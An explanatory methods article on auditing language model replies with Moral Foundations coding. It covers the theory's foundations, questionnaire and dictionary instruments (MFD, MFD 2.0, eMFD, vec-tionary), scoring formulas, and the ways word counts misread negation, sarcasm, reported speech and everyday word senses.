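# Moral Foundations Coding as an Audit of Language Model Outputs: Methods, Errors and Limits

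## Moral Foundations theory and what an audit of model text tries to measure

Moral foundations coding describes the moral content of a text by labeling or scoring it for a handful of moral concerns: Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority, Sanctity and, in some versions, Liberty. The coder may be a person, a word list or a trained model. The categories come from Moral Foundations theory, which psychologists developed in the 2000s to explain why people in different cultures and political camps disagree about right and wrong. Researchers first applied the coding to human texts such as sermons and social media posts. They now also apply it to language model outputs, and some treat the resulting profile as a description of the model's moral leanings.

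Suppose a woman asks two chatbots what to do about her 81-year-old father, who refuses to stop driving although his doctor has told him to. One replies that she should take the keys this week, because he could kill a child at a crossing and would never get over it, and that she should do it gently, because losing the car will hurt him. The other also replies that she should take the keys this week, but its reasons are that the doctor has made the decision, families ought to follow a doctor's orders, and a daughter who respects her father will tell him so to his face.

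Both replies give the same advice, but the first justifies it in terms of Care and the second in terms of Authority. An auditor (someone who examines a model's outputs to characterize its behaviour) would want to know whether the second chatbot appeals to Authority in most family questions, or did so here because the question contained the word "doctor". The auditor would also want to know whether the reasons would change if the daughter mentioned that she was a nurse. If the doctor had cleared the father to drive even though the father plainly could not see the road, would the second chatbot advise following the doctor or protecting the child at the crossing? That depends on what the model gives weight to, which the auditor cannot determine from the moral vocabulary of two replies that agree.

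### The foundations

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first stated the theory in *Intuitive ethics* (2004). They compared lists of virtues from many cultures with anthropologists' taxonomies of morality and evolutionary accounts of how humans and other primates live together. They were looking for widespread moral concerns that already had a plausible published evolutionary explanation. The number of foundations was never quite settled. The 2004 paper concentrated on four and left loyalty to the group to a footnote, as Haidt and Jesse Graham mention in *When Morality Opposes Justice* (2007), where they work with five.

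Haidt and Graham liken a foundation to a taste bud. It produces a quick feeling of approval or disapproval when a person perceives a certain pattern in social life. Cultures differ in how far they build virtues on each of these feelings. In their account, Care grew out of mothers' sensitivity to the suffering of their offspring, and Fairness out of the anger, guilt and gratitude that sustain cooperation between non-relatives. They trace Loyalty to life in small kin-based groups and Authority to life in hierarchies. Sanctity starts from disgust, an emotion that protects the body and that many religions have extended to the soul.

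Each foundation has a virtue side and a vice side. The example sentences below are all about vaccination, so the moral concern changes while the subject stays the same.

| Foundation | Virtue side | Vice side | A sentence in its terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | kindness, compassion | cruelty, violence | "One injection can keep a newborn out of intensive care." |
| Fairness | justice, reciprocity | cheating, discrimination | "People who skip the injection are living off those of us who took it." |
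| Loyalty | patriotism, sacrifice for the group | betrayal, desertion | "This town looks after its own, so roll up your sleeve." |
| Authority | obedience, good leadership | subversion, disorder | "The health officer has given an order and citizens should follow it." |
| Sanctity (or Purity) | chastity, piety, cleanliness | degradation, contamination | "The body is a temple, and that stuff defiles it." |
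| Liberty | independence | domination, oppression | "No official has any business forcing a needle on a free adult." |

The virtue and vice sides of a foundation are easy to misread. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, a collection of 16,123 hand-labelled Reddit comments, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) told annotators that an expression of virtue communicates that good should happen, and an expression of vice communicates that bad should not. "That was a cruel thing to do" therefore counts under Care, on the vice side, even though it describes no kindness, because the writer upholds Care by condemning a breach of it.

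*A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists Liberty among the additions to the original five foundations and traces it to a book Haidt published in 2012. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) also has six foundations, but it splits Fairness into Equality (similar outcomes for all) and Proportionality (rewards in line with merit) and does not include Liberty. Researchers still disagree about the list, and an audit's results depend partly on which version the coder used.

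*Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009), the paper that made the theory famous, warns that "foundations are not values or virtues", a point auditors can easily overlook. A foundation, in their sense, is an evolved piece of psychology that makes some stories and arguments more appealing than others to a growing child. A language model did not evolve as a primate or grow up as a child, so only the theory's list of categories carries over to model text. Any claim about what those categories reveal about a model needs evidence about models.

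### Liberals, conservatives and the two groups of foundations

Graham and colleagues call Care and Fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals. They call Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity the binding foundations, which hold groups together by tying people to roles and duties. They hypothesize that political liberals in the United States base their morality mainly on the individualizing foundations, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly.

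They tested it in four studies. In the first, 1,613 adults rated how relevant various considerations were to their own moral decisions. In the second, 2,212 others did the same and also rated their agreement with moral statements, such as one about obeying a commanding officer. In both studies, as predicted, liberals scored higher on Care and Fairness and conservatives scored higher on the other three. In the third, 8,193 visitors to a research website said how much money they would want to do things such as kick a dog in the head or renounce their citizenship. Conservatives wanted more money to violate the binding foundations, again as predicted. But after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and religious attendance, conservatives also wanted very slightly more to violate Care and Fairness, contrary to the prediction. Graham and colleagues suggest that conservatives are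 more reluctant to trade any moral rule for money. That may well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The fourth study, which used sermons, is the most relevant to text audits.

Atari and colleagues report that other teams have since replicated the difference several times. The difference is between group averages and is a matter of degree. Liberals in the first study did not dismiss the binding foundations, and people across the political spectrum rated Care and Fairness as highly relevant. Graham and colleagues also do not expect the split to fit the left and right everywhere, since socialist movements have often put the group above the individual and right-wing libertarians put the individual first.

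A model whose text emphasizes Care and Fairness does not necessarily lean left, even if people on the left emphasize those foundations, because political moderates also score highest on them. The scoring sheet of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) gives the average scores of politically moderate Americans, on a scale from 0 to 30, as 20.2 for Care, 20.5 for Fairness, 16.0 for Loyalty, 16.5 for Authority and 12.6 for Sanctity. A profile with that shape fits a large part of the American public. Only the size of the gap between these two foundations and the other three, measured against a proper comparison group, could be evidence of a political leaning.

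### Questionnaires, vignettes and free text

The questionnaire, or MFQ, is the oldest of the standard instruments. It has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, split into two parts. In one part, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, for instance whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other, they rate their agreement with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn".

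The MFQ has known weaknesses. Atari and colleagues report that its scales often fall below the usual threshold for internal consistency, especially outside Western samples. They also report that a study of a shorter version in 27 societies found that people in different countries did not respond to the items in comparable ways. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) found that the five-way division poorly fit the answers of more than 11,000 respondents. Graham and colleagues caution that the relevance ratings measure people's theories about themselves, which may not match how they actually judge.

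In an early study, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the MFQ to versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which are now several generations old. They put each item to the model 50 times, took the most frequent rating as its answer and scored the answers with the key meant for people. This method is easy to run, and its results are easy to compare with human data. But it treats a model's rating as a self-report, and Graham and colleagues hesitated to take even a person's self-report at face value.

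The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, replace abstract considerations with short scenarios. Each scenario describes someone breaking the norms of one foundation and, as far as the designers could manage, no other. A scenario in this style might describe a player cheering for the opposing team, or a pupil mocking a classmate's stammer. Respondents rate how wrong the act is. This is closer to actual moral judgment than the MFQ because respondents have a case to judge, though they still answer with a number on a scale that the researcher supplied.

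Graham and colleagues turned to free text for their fourth study because their earlier methods all relied on hypothetical questions, removed from any social setting or real consequences. They wanted to see whether the same differences would appear in what people said to live audiences. Auditors of chatbots have a more direct reason to study free text, which is that users read it. Hardly any user asks a chatbot to fill in the MFQ, but millions ask about their fathers, their landlords and their elections. If a model's moral vocabulary influences anyone, it does so through the answers to those questions.

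For their sermon study, Graham and colleagues first tried speeches from the Republican and Democratic party conventions. They gave up because the speeches contained so much policy, and so many appeals to centrist voters, that simple word counts could not find anything distinctive. Sermons worked better because a preacher addresses one close-knit moral community and usually writes the words. The researchers compared 69 Unitarian sermons, from about the most liberal church in the country, with 34 from Southern Baptists. A public chatbot is much closer to the convention speaker than to either preacher, since its developers want its answers to suit almost everyone. Auditors who count words in those answers may therefore have the same problem the researchers had with the speeches.

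### Frame, topic, stance and value

Interpreting what a coder has found in a text requires distinguishing topic, stance, moral frame and value. The topic is what the text is about, and the stance is the side it takes. The moral frame is the moral concern the text uses to present the issue, whichever side it takes. A value is a lasting disposition to give weight to a consideration across many situations. In the case of the father's car keys, both replies are about an unsafe elderly driver and support the daughter taking action. They differ in moral frame, but provide very little evidence about values.

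A model might summarise a crime report with the sentence "A man of 34 stabbed his neighbour to death on Tuesday night, police said." The topic is harm, which falls under Care, so a word list will probably count the sentence as Care. But the sentence has no moral frame, because it makes no moral appeal. It would begin to make one if the summary described the killing as senseless or included a question about why nobody had protected the neighbour.

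Reported speech makes it harder to decide whose moral views a text expresses. In their coding guide, Trager and colleagues list a retweeted CNN headline in which crowds in Baltimore, chanting "No justice, no peace", protest the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in police custody. Earlier annotators had labelled the headline non-moral, but the new guide labels it Proportionality. The two labels reflect different decisions about whether the crowd's appeal counts as the text's own. Trager and colleagues also tell annotators to treat a retweet as an endorsement of the original message. That rule is reasonable for people on social media, but a similar rule for a model that summarizes the news for a user would attribute to the model the moral views of everyone it quotes.

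Sarcasm also separates a text's words from its moral frame. Under a video of a policeman shoving an old man to the ground, someone writes, "Oh yes, respect the officer's badge." The words belong to the virtue side of Authority, but the writer presents respect for the badge as a reason nobody should accept and wants readers to be moved by the old man on the ground. A coder who labels the comment Authority has coded its vocabulary rather than its moral appeal. Trager and colleagues let annotators mark themselves as only somewhat confident when they suspect sarcasm, which records the doubt in the data but does not resolve it.

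Frame and stance can also differ without irony. A reply that argues for admitting more immigrants might run: "Their sons have served in our army and are buried in our cemeteries. They are our people, and we don't abandon our people." American liberals tend to favour this stance, but the frame is Loyalty, which the 2009 hypothesis associates with conservatives. In a real example, Trager and colleagues assign the Loyalty code to a tweet that condemns vote suppression in Florida as a disgrace to the writer's father, who had fought for freedom and democracy in the First World War. An auditor who adds up the binding foundations in texts like these and reports a conservative lean has mistaken the moral terms of an argument for its conclusion.

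In the last case, topic, stance and frame are all clear. A user asks for a speech in favour of compulsory national service to deliver at a veterans' club, and the model writes three paragraphs on duty, the flag and what the young owe the old. Every annotator would code it as Loyalty and Authority. Another user asks for the opposing speech for a student society and gets three paragraphs on freedom and wasted years. Each speech has its frame because the request called for one. Together they show that the model can write in both frames, and perhaps what it associates with veterans and students, but neither shows that it would give any weight to loyalty or liberty in its own advice.

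### From words to values

Drawing a claim about values from text requires three inferences. The auditor infers a moral frame from the words, then a stable pattern from the frames in many texts, then a value from the pattern. Any one of these inferences can fail even if the other two are sound.

The sermon study shows how word counts can misidentify a text's moral frame. Graham and colleagues counted words from a list of 295 words and word stems, which they had sorted by foundation. The results matched their predictions for four foundations but not for Loyalty. Loyalty words made up 0.52 per cent of the Unitarian text and 0.22 per cent of the Baptist text, which made the liberal Unitarian preachers look more than twice as devoted to the group. The researchers then had raters read every use of the 23 words that drove the differences between the churches. The raters read 3,281 passages in context,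 without knowing which church each came from. A passage scored 1 if it supported the foundation, −1 if it rejected it and 0 if it was unclear or irrelevant. On this measure the Baptists scored higher on Loyalty, 0.44 to 0.26. The Unitarians had been using words such as "group" and "individual" to argue for independence from the group. Most Unitarian uses of "war", which the list files under Care, were about Iraq, whereas the Baptists tended to mean a war between heaven and hell.

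Reading in context takes a lot of work and does not always settle which label is right. Trager and colleagues give the example of a post that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". The concern is probably Equality if the writer campaigns for civil rights, but more likely Purity if the writer is a conservative Christian. Annotators of human posts can sometimes use what they know about the author. A chatbot has no biography to consult, and an annotator who guesses at the model's politics to choose the label has assumed what the audit was meant to measure.

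Even if the frames are identified correctly, whether they show a stable pattern depends on which texts the auditor collected. Wang and Inbar, who study the moral language of political elites, note that earlier studies found inconsistent links between ideology and moral language, and that the results depended on the dictionary. They suggest the inconsistency arose partly because researchers often looked at rhetoric about particular issues, and liberals may moralize more than conservatives on some issues and less on others. The choice of prompts could affect an audit in the same way, since a set heavy on policing will draw a lot of Authority language from almost any model.

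Abdulhai and colleagues tested stability directly, though with the MFQ rather than free text. Scores stayed fairly steady when they put 50 randomly chosen pieces of dialogue from books before the questionnaire. Scores moved when they told the model to be politically liberal or conservative, or used prompts selected to raise one foundation's score. For an auditor, this means a profile can stay steady after irrelevant text and still change after one sentence about who the model is supposed to be. Such sentences are common in actual use, because companies write instructions for the chatbots they deploy and users describe themselves.

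Inferring a model's values from patterns in its text is the hardest step to check. If a developer trained a model to open every reply with sympathy, its text would score high on Care whether or not anyone's suffering affected its recommendations. To learn about the model's values, an auditor has to look at its choices, preferably ones where two moral concerns conflict. In a similar test, Abdulhai and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that had raised one of its foundation scores, then a dialogue in which it had to decide how much to donate to Save the Children. It gave 39 per cent less with the prompt that prioritised avoiding harm than with the one that prioritised loyalty. The moral prompt did affect the decision, but in a direction few people would predict from the labels. This was one task and one old model, so the result should not carry much weight on its own, but it is enough to show that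 a high Care score does not guarantee caring conduct.

Even for people, the last step holds only for some foundations. Trager and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Brendan Kennedy and colleagues compared participants' Facebook updates with their answers to the MFQ. People with stronger concerns about Care, Fairness and Purity used more of the matching words, but the researchers found no such relationship for Loyalty and Authority. Statistical models that used a person's whole vocabulary, not just the openly moral words, predicted the person's concerns considerably better. Kennedy and colleagues could check the words against a separate measure of each person's concerns. An auditor who tries the same check on a chatbot has to get the questionnaire answers from the model too, and those answers are also text produced in response to a prompt.

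## How a moral foundations dictionary scores a text

A moral foundations dictionary links words to foundations. A program looks up each word of a text in the dictionary and turns the matches into one score per foundation. The method needs no training data, and anyone can see which words produced a score. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as still the most popular automatic way to detect moral foundations. Most researchers use the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), MFD 2.0 or the extended version (eMFD). Their makers chose the words in different ways, and the same reply can lean towards Authority with one dictionary and towards Care with another.

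### Two lists that experts chose

Graham, Haidt and Nosek made the original MFD for their sermon study. They took words from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues, and kept those they thought best expressed support for a foundation or a breach of it. The GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide and scores articles with the dictionary, lists eleven categories: virtue and vice for each of five foundations, plus one for general moral words. Some categories have older names, with "Harm" used for Care and "Ingroup" for Loyalty.

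Many entries are stems that end in an asterisk, so "attack\*" matches "attack", "attacks", "attacked" and "attacker". The dictionary's makers could easily have put some entries under a different foundation. According to *Quantifying moral foundations from various topics on Twitter conversations* (2016), the original list has "terroris\*" under Ingroup and "insurgent" under Authority. The study extended the list based on which words appeared together in conversations about immorality. In the extended list, "insurgent" is under Care and "terroris\*" is under both Care and Ingroup.

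Jeremy Frimer developed MFD 2.0 with Haidt, Graham and two others, and they described it in an unpublished 2019 manuscript. They again started with words that experts had picked, then searched for more candidates in a word embedding, a model that places words with similar meanings close together. According to *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0*, a page from the text-analysis software company Provalis Research, the lists grew from about 32 words per category to about 210. The page also describes how Frimer's team tested the new lists on essays of about 100 words by more than 1,000 people from 58 countries, each essay on one of the ten virtue or vice categories. The team checked whether a category's words were more frequent in essays about that category than in the others, and the new lists did better on average than the old ones.

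That is a fairly easy test, because a person asked to write about loyalty will probably use the word "loyalty". A chatbot answering a question about an elderly driver may appeal to a moral concern without naming it, so good results on the essays may not carry over to its replies.

Auditors also need to check which list their software contains. A widely used package for the statistical language R has a dictionary named "MFD", without a version number, but the list is version 2.0, according to quanteda's documentation, *data_dictionary_MFD* (2023). A researcher could load it, write "we used the Moral Foundations Dictionary", cite the 2009 paper and mislead readers about what the program counted.

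### How crowd workers produced the eMFD

Frederic Hopp and colleagues thought experts were the wrong people to choose the words. They saw moral judgments as mostly quick intuitions, so a few specialists deliberating over isolated words might miss what ordinary readers find morally relevant. The Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* summarises their alternative, in which ordinary people marked moral passages in news articles and the researchers used the markings to calculate a weight for each word.

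1. **Articles.** Hopp's team collected online news articles of at least 500 words from November 2016 to January 2017. The ten outlets included The New York Times, CNN, Fox News and Breitbart. The team dropped articles that contained no word from the original MFD, so the old list helped to select the material for the new one.
2. **Highlighting.** The team recruited 854 people in the United States. For each article, a person received one foundation at random and highlighted every passage that seemed to express it. Someone with Care was looking only for Care. The 557 people who finished produced 63,958 highlights.
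3. **Cleaning.** The team discarded highlights of fewer than three words, the work of people who had spent less than 45 minutes on the task, and articles that only readers with a single foundation had seen. About 36,000 highlights from 991 articles remained. Software split them into words and removed function words such as "the", along with names and numbers.
4. **Weights.** For each word and each foundation, the team divided the number of times readers had highlighted the word by the number of times readers with that foundation had seen it. If Care readers saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its Care weight would be 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. Every word received five weights, one per foundation.
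5. **Frequency filters.** A word stayed in only if it appeared in at least five highlights for some one foundation, and if readers had seen it at least ten times under each of the five. Of 15,953 different words, 3,270 survived.
6. **Valence.** A sentiment tool called VADER rated the tone of each highlight from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). A word's valence for a foundation is the average tone of the highlights in which it appeared. This replaces the separate virtue and vice lists.

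The 0.8 for "kill" was the team's made-up example. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2022) report the actual entry in *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* as a Care weight of 0.40 and a Care valence of −0.69. So even "kill" appeared outside the highlights more often than inside them when people were looking for Care.

Each word has its own weight, but the weights come from whole passages that people highlighted. If a reader assigned to Care highlighted "the gunman killed three shoppers near the station", then "shoppers" and "station" counted toward Care as well as "killed". Over many articles, a word like "station" will also appear in many passages that nobody highlights, so its weight should be low. But it will rarely be zero, which matters a great deal when the weights are averaged.

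The weights also come from one country and one kind of text, mainly political news from the weeks around Donald Trump's first election. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) translated the eMFD's words by machine to score the reasoning of language models in several languages, then translated them back into English as a check and had native speakers review the doubtful ones. Even a translation that preserves a word's meaning doesn't show whether readers in another country would have highlighted the same passages.

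Hopp's team tested the eMFD on 1,985 further articles from the same collection. Breitbart's articles scored higher on Loyalty and Authority, and The Huffington Post's scored higher on Care and Fairness, which fits the 2009 hypothesis about conservatives and liberals. The eMFD explained only 2.9 per cent of the variation in how often people shared an article on Facebook, but this was about four times as much as the older dictionaries explained. Articles about killing tended to have higher Care scores, with a correlation of 0.36.

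The correlation with killing is weak evidence that the dictionary measures moral frames, because a dictionary that detected only topics would pass the test just as well. None of these tests compared an article's score with a human reader's judgment of the same article. The eMFD is also not clearly the best list that highlighting can produce. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) used the same platform to build a dictionary for a rival theory, Morality as Cooperation, and it outperformed earlier dictionaries, including the eMFD, in most of ten tests.

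### How large the dictionaries are

Published sizes for the dictionaries differ, mainly because the original MFD contains stems. It has about 300 entries if each stem counts once (295 in the version for the sermon study), and nearly 600 words if every full word that a stem covers counts separately (the figure Nguyen and colleagues give). MFD 2.0 lists roughly 2,000 full words. Zangari and colleagues count 2,014, while 210 words in each of ten categories would make 2,100, but this difference is too small to affect an audit.

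The eMFD has 3,270 full words. The figure Zangari and colleagues give for the dictionary, 35,985 text samples, is roughly the number of highlights used to build it. Hopp's team also released a 689-word version for psychology experiments that assigns each word only to the foundation where its weight is highest.

The three lists share few words. Nguyen and colleagues found that the original MFD and MFD 2.0 have 281 words in common, less than half of the older list. In the eMFD, 89.5 per cent of the words appear in neither of the others. The dictionaries also treat the forms of a word differently. MFD 2.0 has "desecrate" in all its forms, but it has "deify" without "deified", so a program that looks for exact matches will miss the past tense. Reducing every word to its base form before the lookup would fix that, but it would damage an eMFD score because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, "bring"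 and "brought" have different weights there.

### From matches to scores

Once a program has found the matches, there are three common ways to turn them into a number. The simplest is density:

*Care density = Care words in the text ÷ all words in the text*

A 40-word reply with two Care words has a Care density of 2/40, which is 0.05, or 5 per 100 words. The *other materials* page of the theory's website describes the original MFD as a dictionary for the word-counting program LIWC that gives the proportion of virtue and vice words for each foundation. For the eMFD, the GDELT Project's *Extended Moral Foundation Dictionary eMFD added to GCAM* recommends the same division to find how dense an article is in dictionary words of any kind.

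Density depends partly on how many words the dictionary lists for each foundation, since a longer list will match more words in a text. *Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* (2018) corrects for this by also dividing density by the number of entries in the category. This assumes that each extra entry adds about as many matches as the last. But a few common words usually account for most of a list's matches, so the method may over-correct for lists with many rare words.

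Some researchers want to know the mix of moral concerns rather than the amount, and for that they calculate a share:

*Care share = Care words ÷ words that match any foundation*

The shares of all the foundations add up to one, so a rise in one foundation's share must lower another's, even if the text uses the second foundation's words just as often. Suppose that, per 1,000 words, model A uses 10 Care words and 10 Authority words, while model B uses 30 and 10. Authority's share is 50 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B, although both use Authority words at the same rate. An auditor who looked only at shares would wrongly report that B appeals to Authority half as much. A claim that one concern grows at another's expense therefore needs densities as well as shares to support it.

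A share is also undefined for a reply with no matches, because it would mean dividing zero by zero. Many chatbot replies have no matches. If the auditor drops them without saying so, the profile describes only the replies in which the model used moral words, and a model that moralises in one answer out of a hundred can look the same as one that moralises in every answer.

With the eMFD, researchers normally use a mean:

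*Care score = sum of the Care weights of the matched words ÷ number of matched words*

The program does the same for the other four foundations and averages the valences separately. It ignores words that aren't in the dictionary. Almost every word in the dictionary, however ordinary, has some weight on every foundation, so a reply with no moral content still scores above zero on all five.

Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest how high this floor may be. They applied the eMFD to sentences about each of 6,530 characters in 624 fairy tales. On every foundation, the averages for male and female characters fell between 0.086 and 0.111. Fairy tales are full of cruelty and obedience, so these scores include some real moral content, but they vary strikingly little. The largest gap between male and female characters was about 0.003. With so many characters, a gap of that size can be statistically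 significant, as it was here, even if no reader could notice it in the stories.

The program counts every dictionary word as "moral", and in the same texts it found on average about three such words for every two others. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of eMFD matches in a Reddit post had a correlation of 0.98 with the post's length, compared with 0.59 for the original MFD, so counting eMFD matches is close to counting words. An auditor who uses the mean should also score comparable replies with no moral content, such as recipes or directions to the station, and report how much higher the other replies score.

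Scores also depend on the software. sanlab-ntu's *eMFDscore*, a copy of the scoring package from Hopp's team, removes function words before looking up the rest, and for every dictionary it also returns the ratio of moral to non-moral words. In a variant of the package, PyPI's *A forked emfd from emfdscore*, the user chooses between "all" and "single" probabilities, and between sentiment and vice–virtue output. An audit that reports only "eMFD scores" omits details needed to reproduce them.

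### One reply, three profiles

A 20-word reply to the woman whose father will not stop driving might read, "Your father has injured nobody yet, but he could kill someone. Show him respect, and take the car keys today."

The original MFD has "kill" under Care and "father\*" and "respect" under Authority, but no entry for "injured". That makes one Care word and two Authority words, or densities of 5 and 10 per 100 words. MFD 2.0 has "kill" and "injured" under Care and "father" and "respect" under Authority, so the two foundations tie at 10.

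Both Care words are vice words, and both Authority words are virtue words. The reply's whole argument is that somebody might die, but it would score 0 on Care and 10 on Authority if the auditor reported only the virtue categories.

For the eMFD, the program first removes function words and other very common words. Suppose this leaves "father", "injured", "kill", "respect", "car", "keys" and "today", and that all except "keys" are in the dictionary. In the table below, the Care weight of "kill" is the published value, and all other weights are illustrative.

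| Word | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| injured | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| respect | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| father | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| car | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| today | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| **Mean** | **0.20** | **0.10** | **0.11** | **0.12** | **0.10** |

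Giving "respect" more weight on Care than on Authority has some basis in the real eMFD file. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), a language model sorted the eMFD's strongest words into themes, and "respect" and "honor" appear under Care. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), by contrast, gives the same two words as examples of Authority in MFD 2.0.

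The next table puts the results together, with each foundation's share in brackets.

| Dictionary and score | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MFD, per 100 words | 5 (33%) | 0 | 0 | 10 (67%) | 0 |
| MFD 2.0, per 100 words | 10 (50%) | 0 | 0 | 10 (50%) | 0 |
| eMFD, mean weight | 0.20 (32%) | 0.10 (16%) | 0.11 (17%) | 0.12 (19%) | 0.10 (16%) |

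With the original MFD, Authority scores twice as high as Care. With MFD 2.0 they are equal, only because of the word "injured". With the eMFD, Care scores highest, and the reply also appears to contain a fair amount of Loyalty, Sanctity and Fairness, none of which a reader would find in it. In a reply this short, one word can decide the ranking. Over thousands of replies, such errors partly cancel out if they are random, but a word like "father", which comes from the user's question, shifts the scores in the same direction every time that question comes up.

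The reply "The car is here today" has no moral content, and the original MFD and MFD 2.0 match none of its words. The eMFD matches "car" and "today", and the weights above give means of 0.08 for Care, 0.065 for Fairness, 0.07 each for Loyalty and Authority, and 0.055 for Sanctity. A bar chart of these means would look like a moral profile with a slight preference for Care.

Long answers also score closer to the floor. Suppose the chatbot adds a paragraph on setting up a taxi account to its first reply, and the paragraph contains 18 matched words with an average Care weight of 0.08. The Care score falls from 0.20 to (6 × 0.20 + 18 × 0.08) ÷ 24 = 0.11. The reply still contains the same appeal in the same words, but it now scores only slightly above a reply about where the car is. Density also falls when a reply gets longer, while the MFD shares don't change if the extra words match nothing.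 The choice of formula can therefore change the result of a comparison between a terse model and a wordy one.

### Scoring by similarity of meaning

Short texts are hard for any word list to score. "An ambulance took the toddler away unconscious" has no match in the original MFD, so its Care score is zero even though it describes a child in danger. Longer lists help, but nobody can list every word that might matter. Embedding methods try to address this by measuring how close the words of a text are in meaning to the words in the dictionary.

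A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. A program learns these numbers from the other words that appear near that word in a very large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

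Justin Garten and colleagues used word vectors in 2018 in a method they called distributed dictionary representations. They average the vectors of a few seed words, for example "kindness", "compassion", "nurture" and "empathy", to get one vector for Care. They also average the vectors of the words in the text, and the cosine between the two averages is the text's Care score. "Ambulance" and "unconscious" can contribute to the score even though neither is on any list. The method still depends on its seed words, and Nguyen and colleagues describe choosing good ones as a major practical challenge.

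Averages of this kind do not capture the opposition between virtue and vice well, because the average of the harm words does not usually point in the opposite direction from the average of the care words. SemAxis, a related method, subtracts one average from the other to get a line from harm to care, then measures where each word falls along it. But it weights all the seed words equally, so "slap" influences the line as much as "murder".

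The vec-tionary, which communication researchers published in 2025, uses the eMFD to weight words. Each eMFD word gets a target for each foundation. The word's weight sets the size of the target, and its valence sets the sign. The target for "kill" on Care, for example, is −0.40. A program then searches the 300-dimensional space for the direction whose cosines with the eMFD words are as close as possible to their targets. Any word with a vector gets a score from its cosine with that direction, even if it isn't in the eMFD.

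The developers calculate three numbers for a text from these word scores. Strength is the mean of the scores with their signs removed. Valence is the mean with the signs left in. Ambivalence is the variance of the scores, which is high when a text mixes words from both ends of the scale. Suppose a text has three words with Care scores of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. Its strength is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.33, and its valence is 0 because the positive and negative scores cancel. Its ambivalence is (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.14. A post about saving refugees from a massacre might score this way, and valence alone would not distinguish it from a post that has nothing to do with Care.

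The developers compared the vec-tionary with the eMFD on tweets about COVID-19 from the summer of 2020. They had 3,473 people pick which tweet in a pair expressed a given foundation more strongly. They used these choices to rank 2,000 tweets for each foundation. For Care, Loyalty and Authority, the vec-tionary's ranking was closer to the human ranking than the eMFD's was, but the two did not differ reliably for Fairness and Sanctity.

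The vec-tionary improves on the eMFD, but from a low base. In one of the comparisons for Care, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the vec-tionary's similarity to the human ranking was 0.16 and the eMFD's was 0.12, which the developers report as an improvement of a third. The vec-tionary's similarity to the eMFD in the same comparison was 0.26, so its ranking was closer to that of the dictionary it was built from than to the human ranking it was meant to match.

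Strength also has a floor above zero, for much the same reason as the eMFD mean. Hardly any word is exactly at right angles to the Care direction, and every small deviation adds to the score because strength ignores whether it is positive or negative. The embedding in the published version also gives each word a single vector, so "kill" contributes the same amount to "he could kill someone" as to "these shoes kill my feet".

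## Where dictionary scores go wrong

Every moral foundations dictionary relies on the assumption that a listed word signals the same moral concern wherever it appears. This assumption often fails in ordinary chatbot prose, and some of the failures raise one model's score more than another's. The chatbot sentences below are invented unless a source is named.

### Errors in single sentences

Plain word counts ignore negation. The reply "This isn't about loyalty or respect. You're allowed to change dentists" contains one Loyalty word and one Authority word in MFD 2.0, although its point is that neither concern applies. Sometimes the count identifies the right foundation, but the matched word refers to something that didn't happen. The reply about the father's car keys does appeal to Care, but it matches on "injured" in the phrase "has injured nobody yet". Raters in the sermon study could give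 a passage −1 for rejecting a foundation, but a plain word count has no equivalent score.

Word lists from outside Moral Foundations theory have the same weakness. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which uses word lists to analyse how models explain their moral judgments, classifies "wrong" and "bad" as harsh moral terms, so a plain count would score "You did nothing wrong" as a harsh judgment.

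Many listed words also have everyday senses with no moral content. The original MFD has "joint" under Loyalty and "balance" under Fairness, so "Your joint account has a balance of £240" matches the dictionary twice. "Put organic waste in the brown bin" contains two Sanctity words from MFD 2.0, a density of 29 per 100 words. The eMFD's weights do not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues list examples of its Care words in order of weight, beginning with "tortured", "pocket", "cruel" and "harsh". "Pocket" presumably got its high weight from news stories about people getting hurt, but it would also raise the Care score of advice on where to keep a passport.

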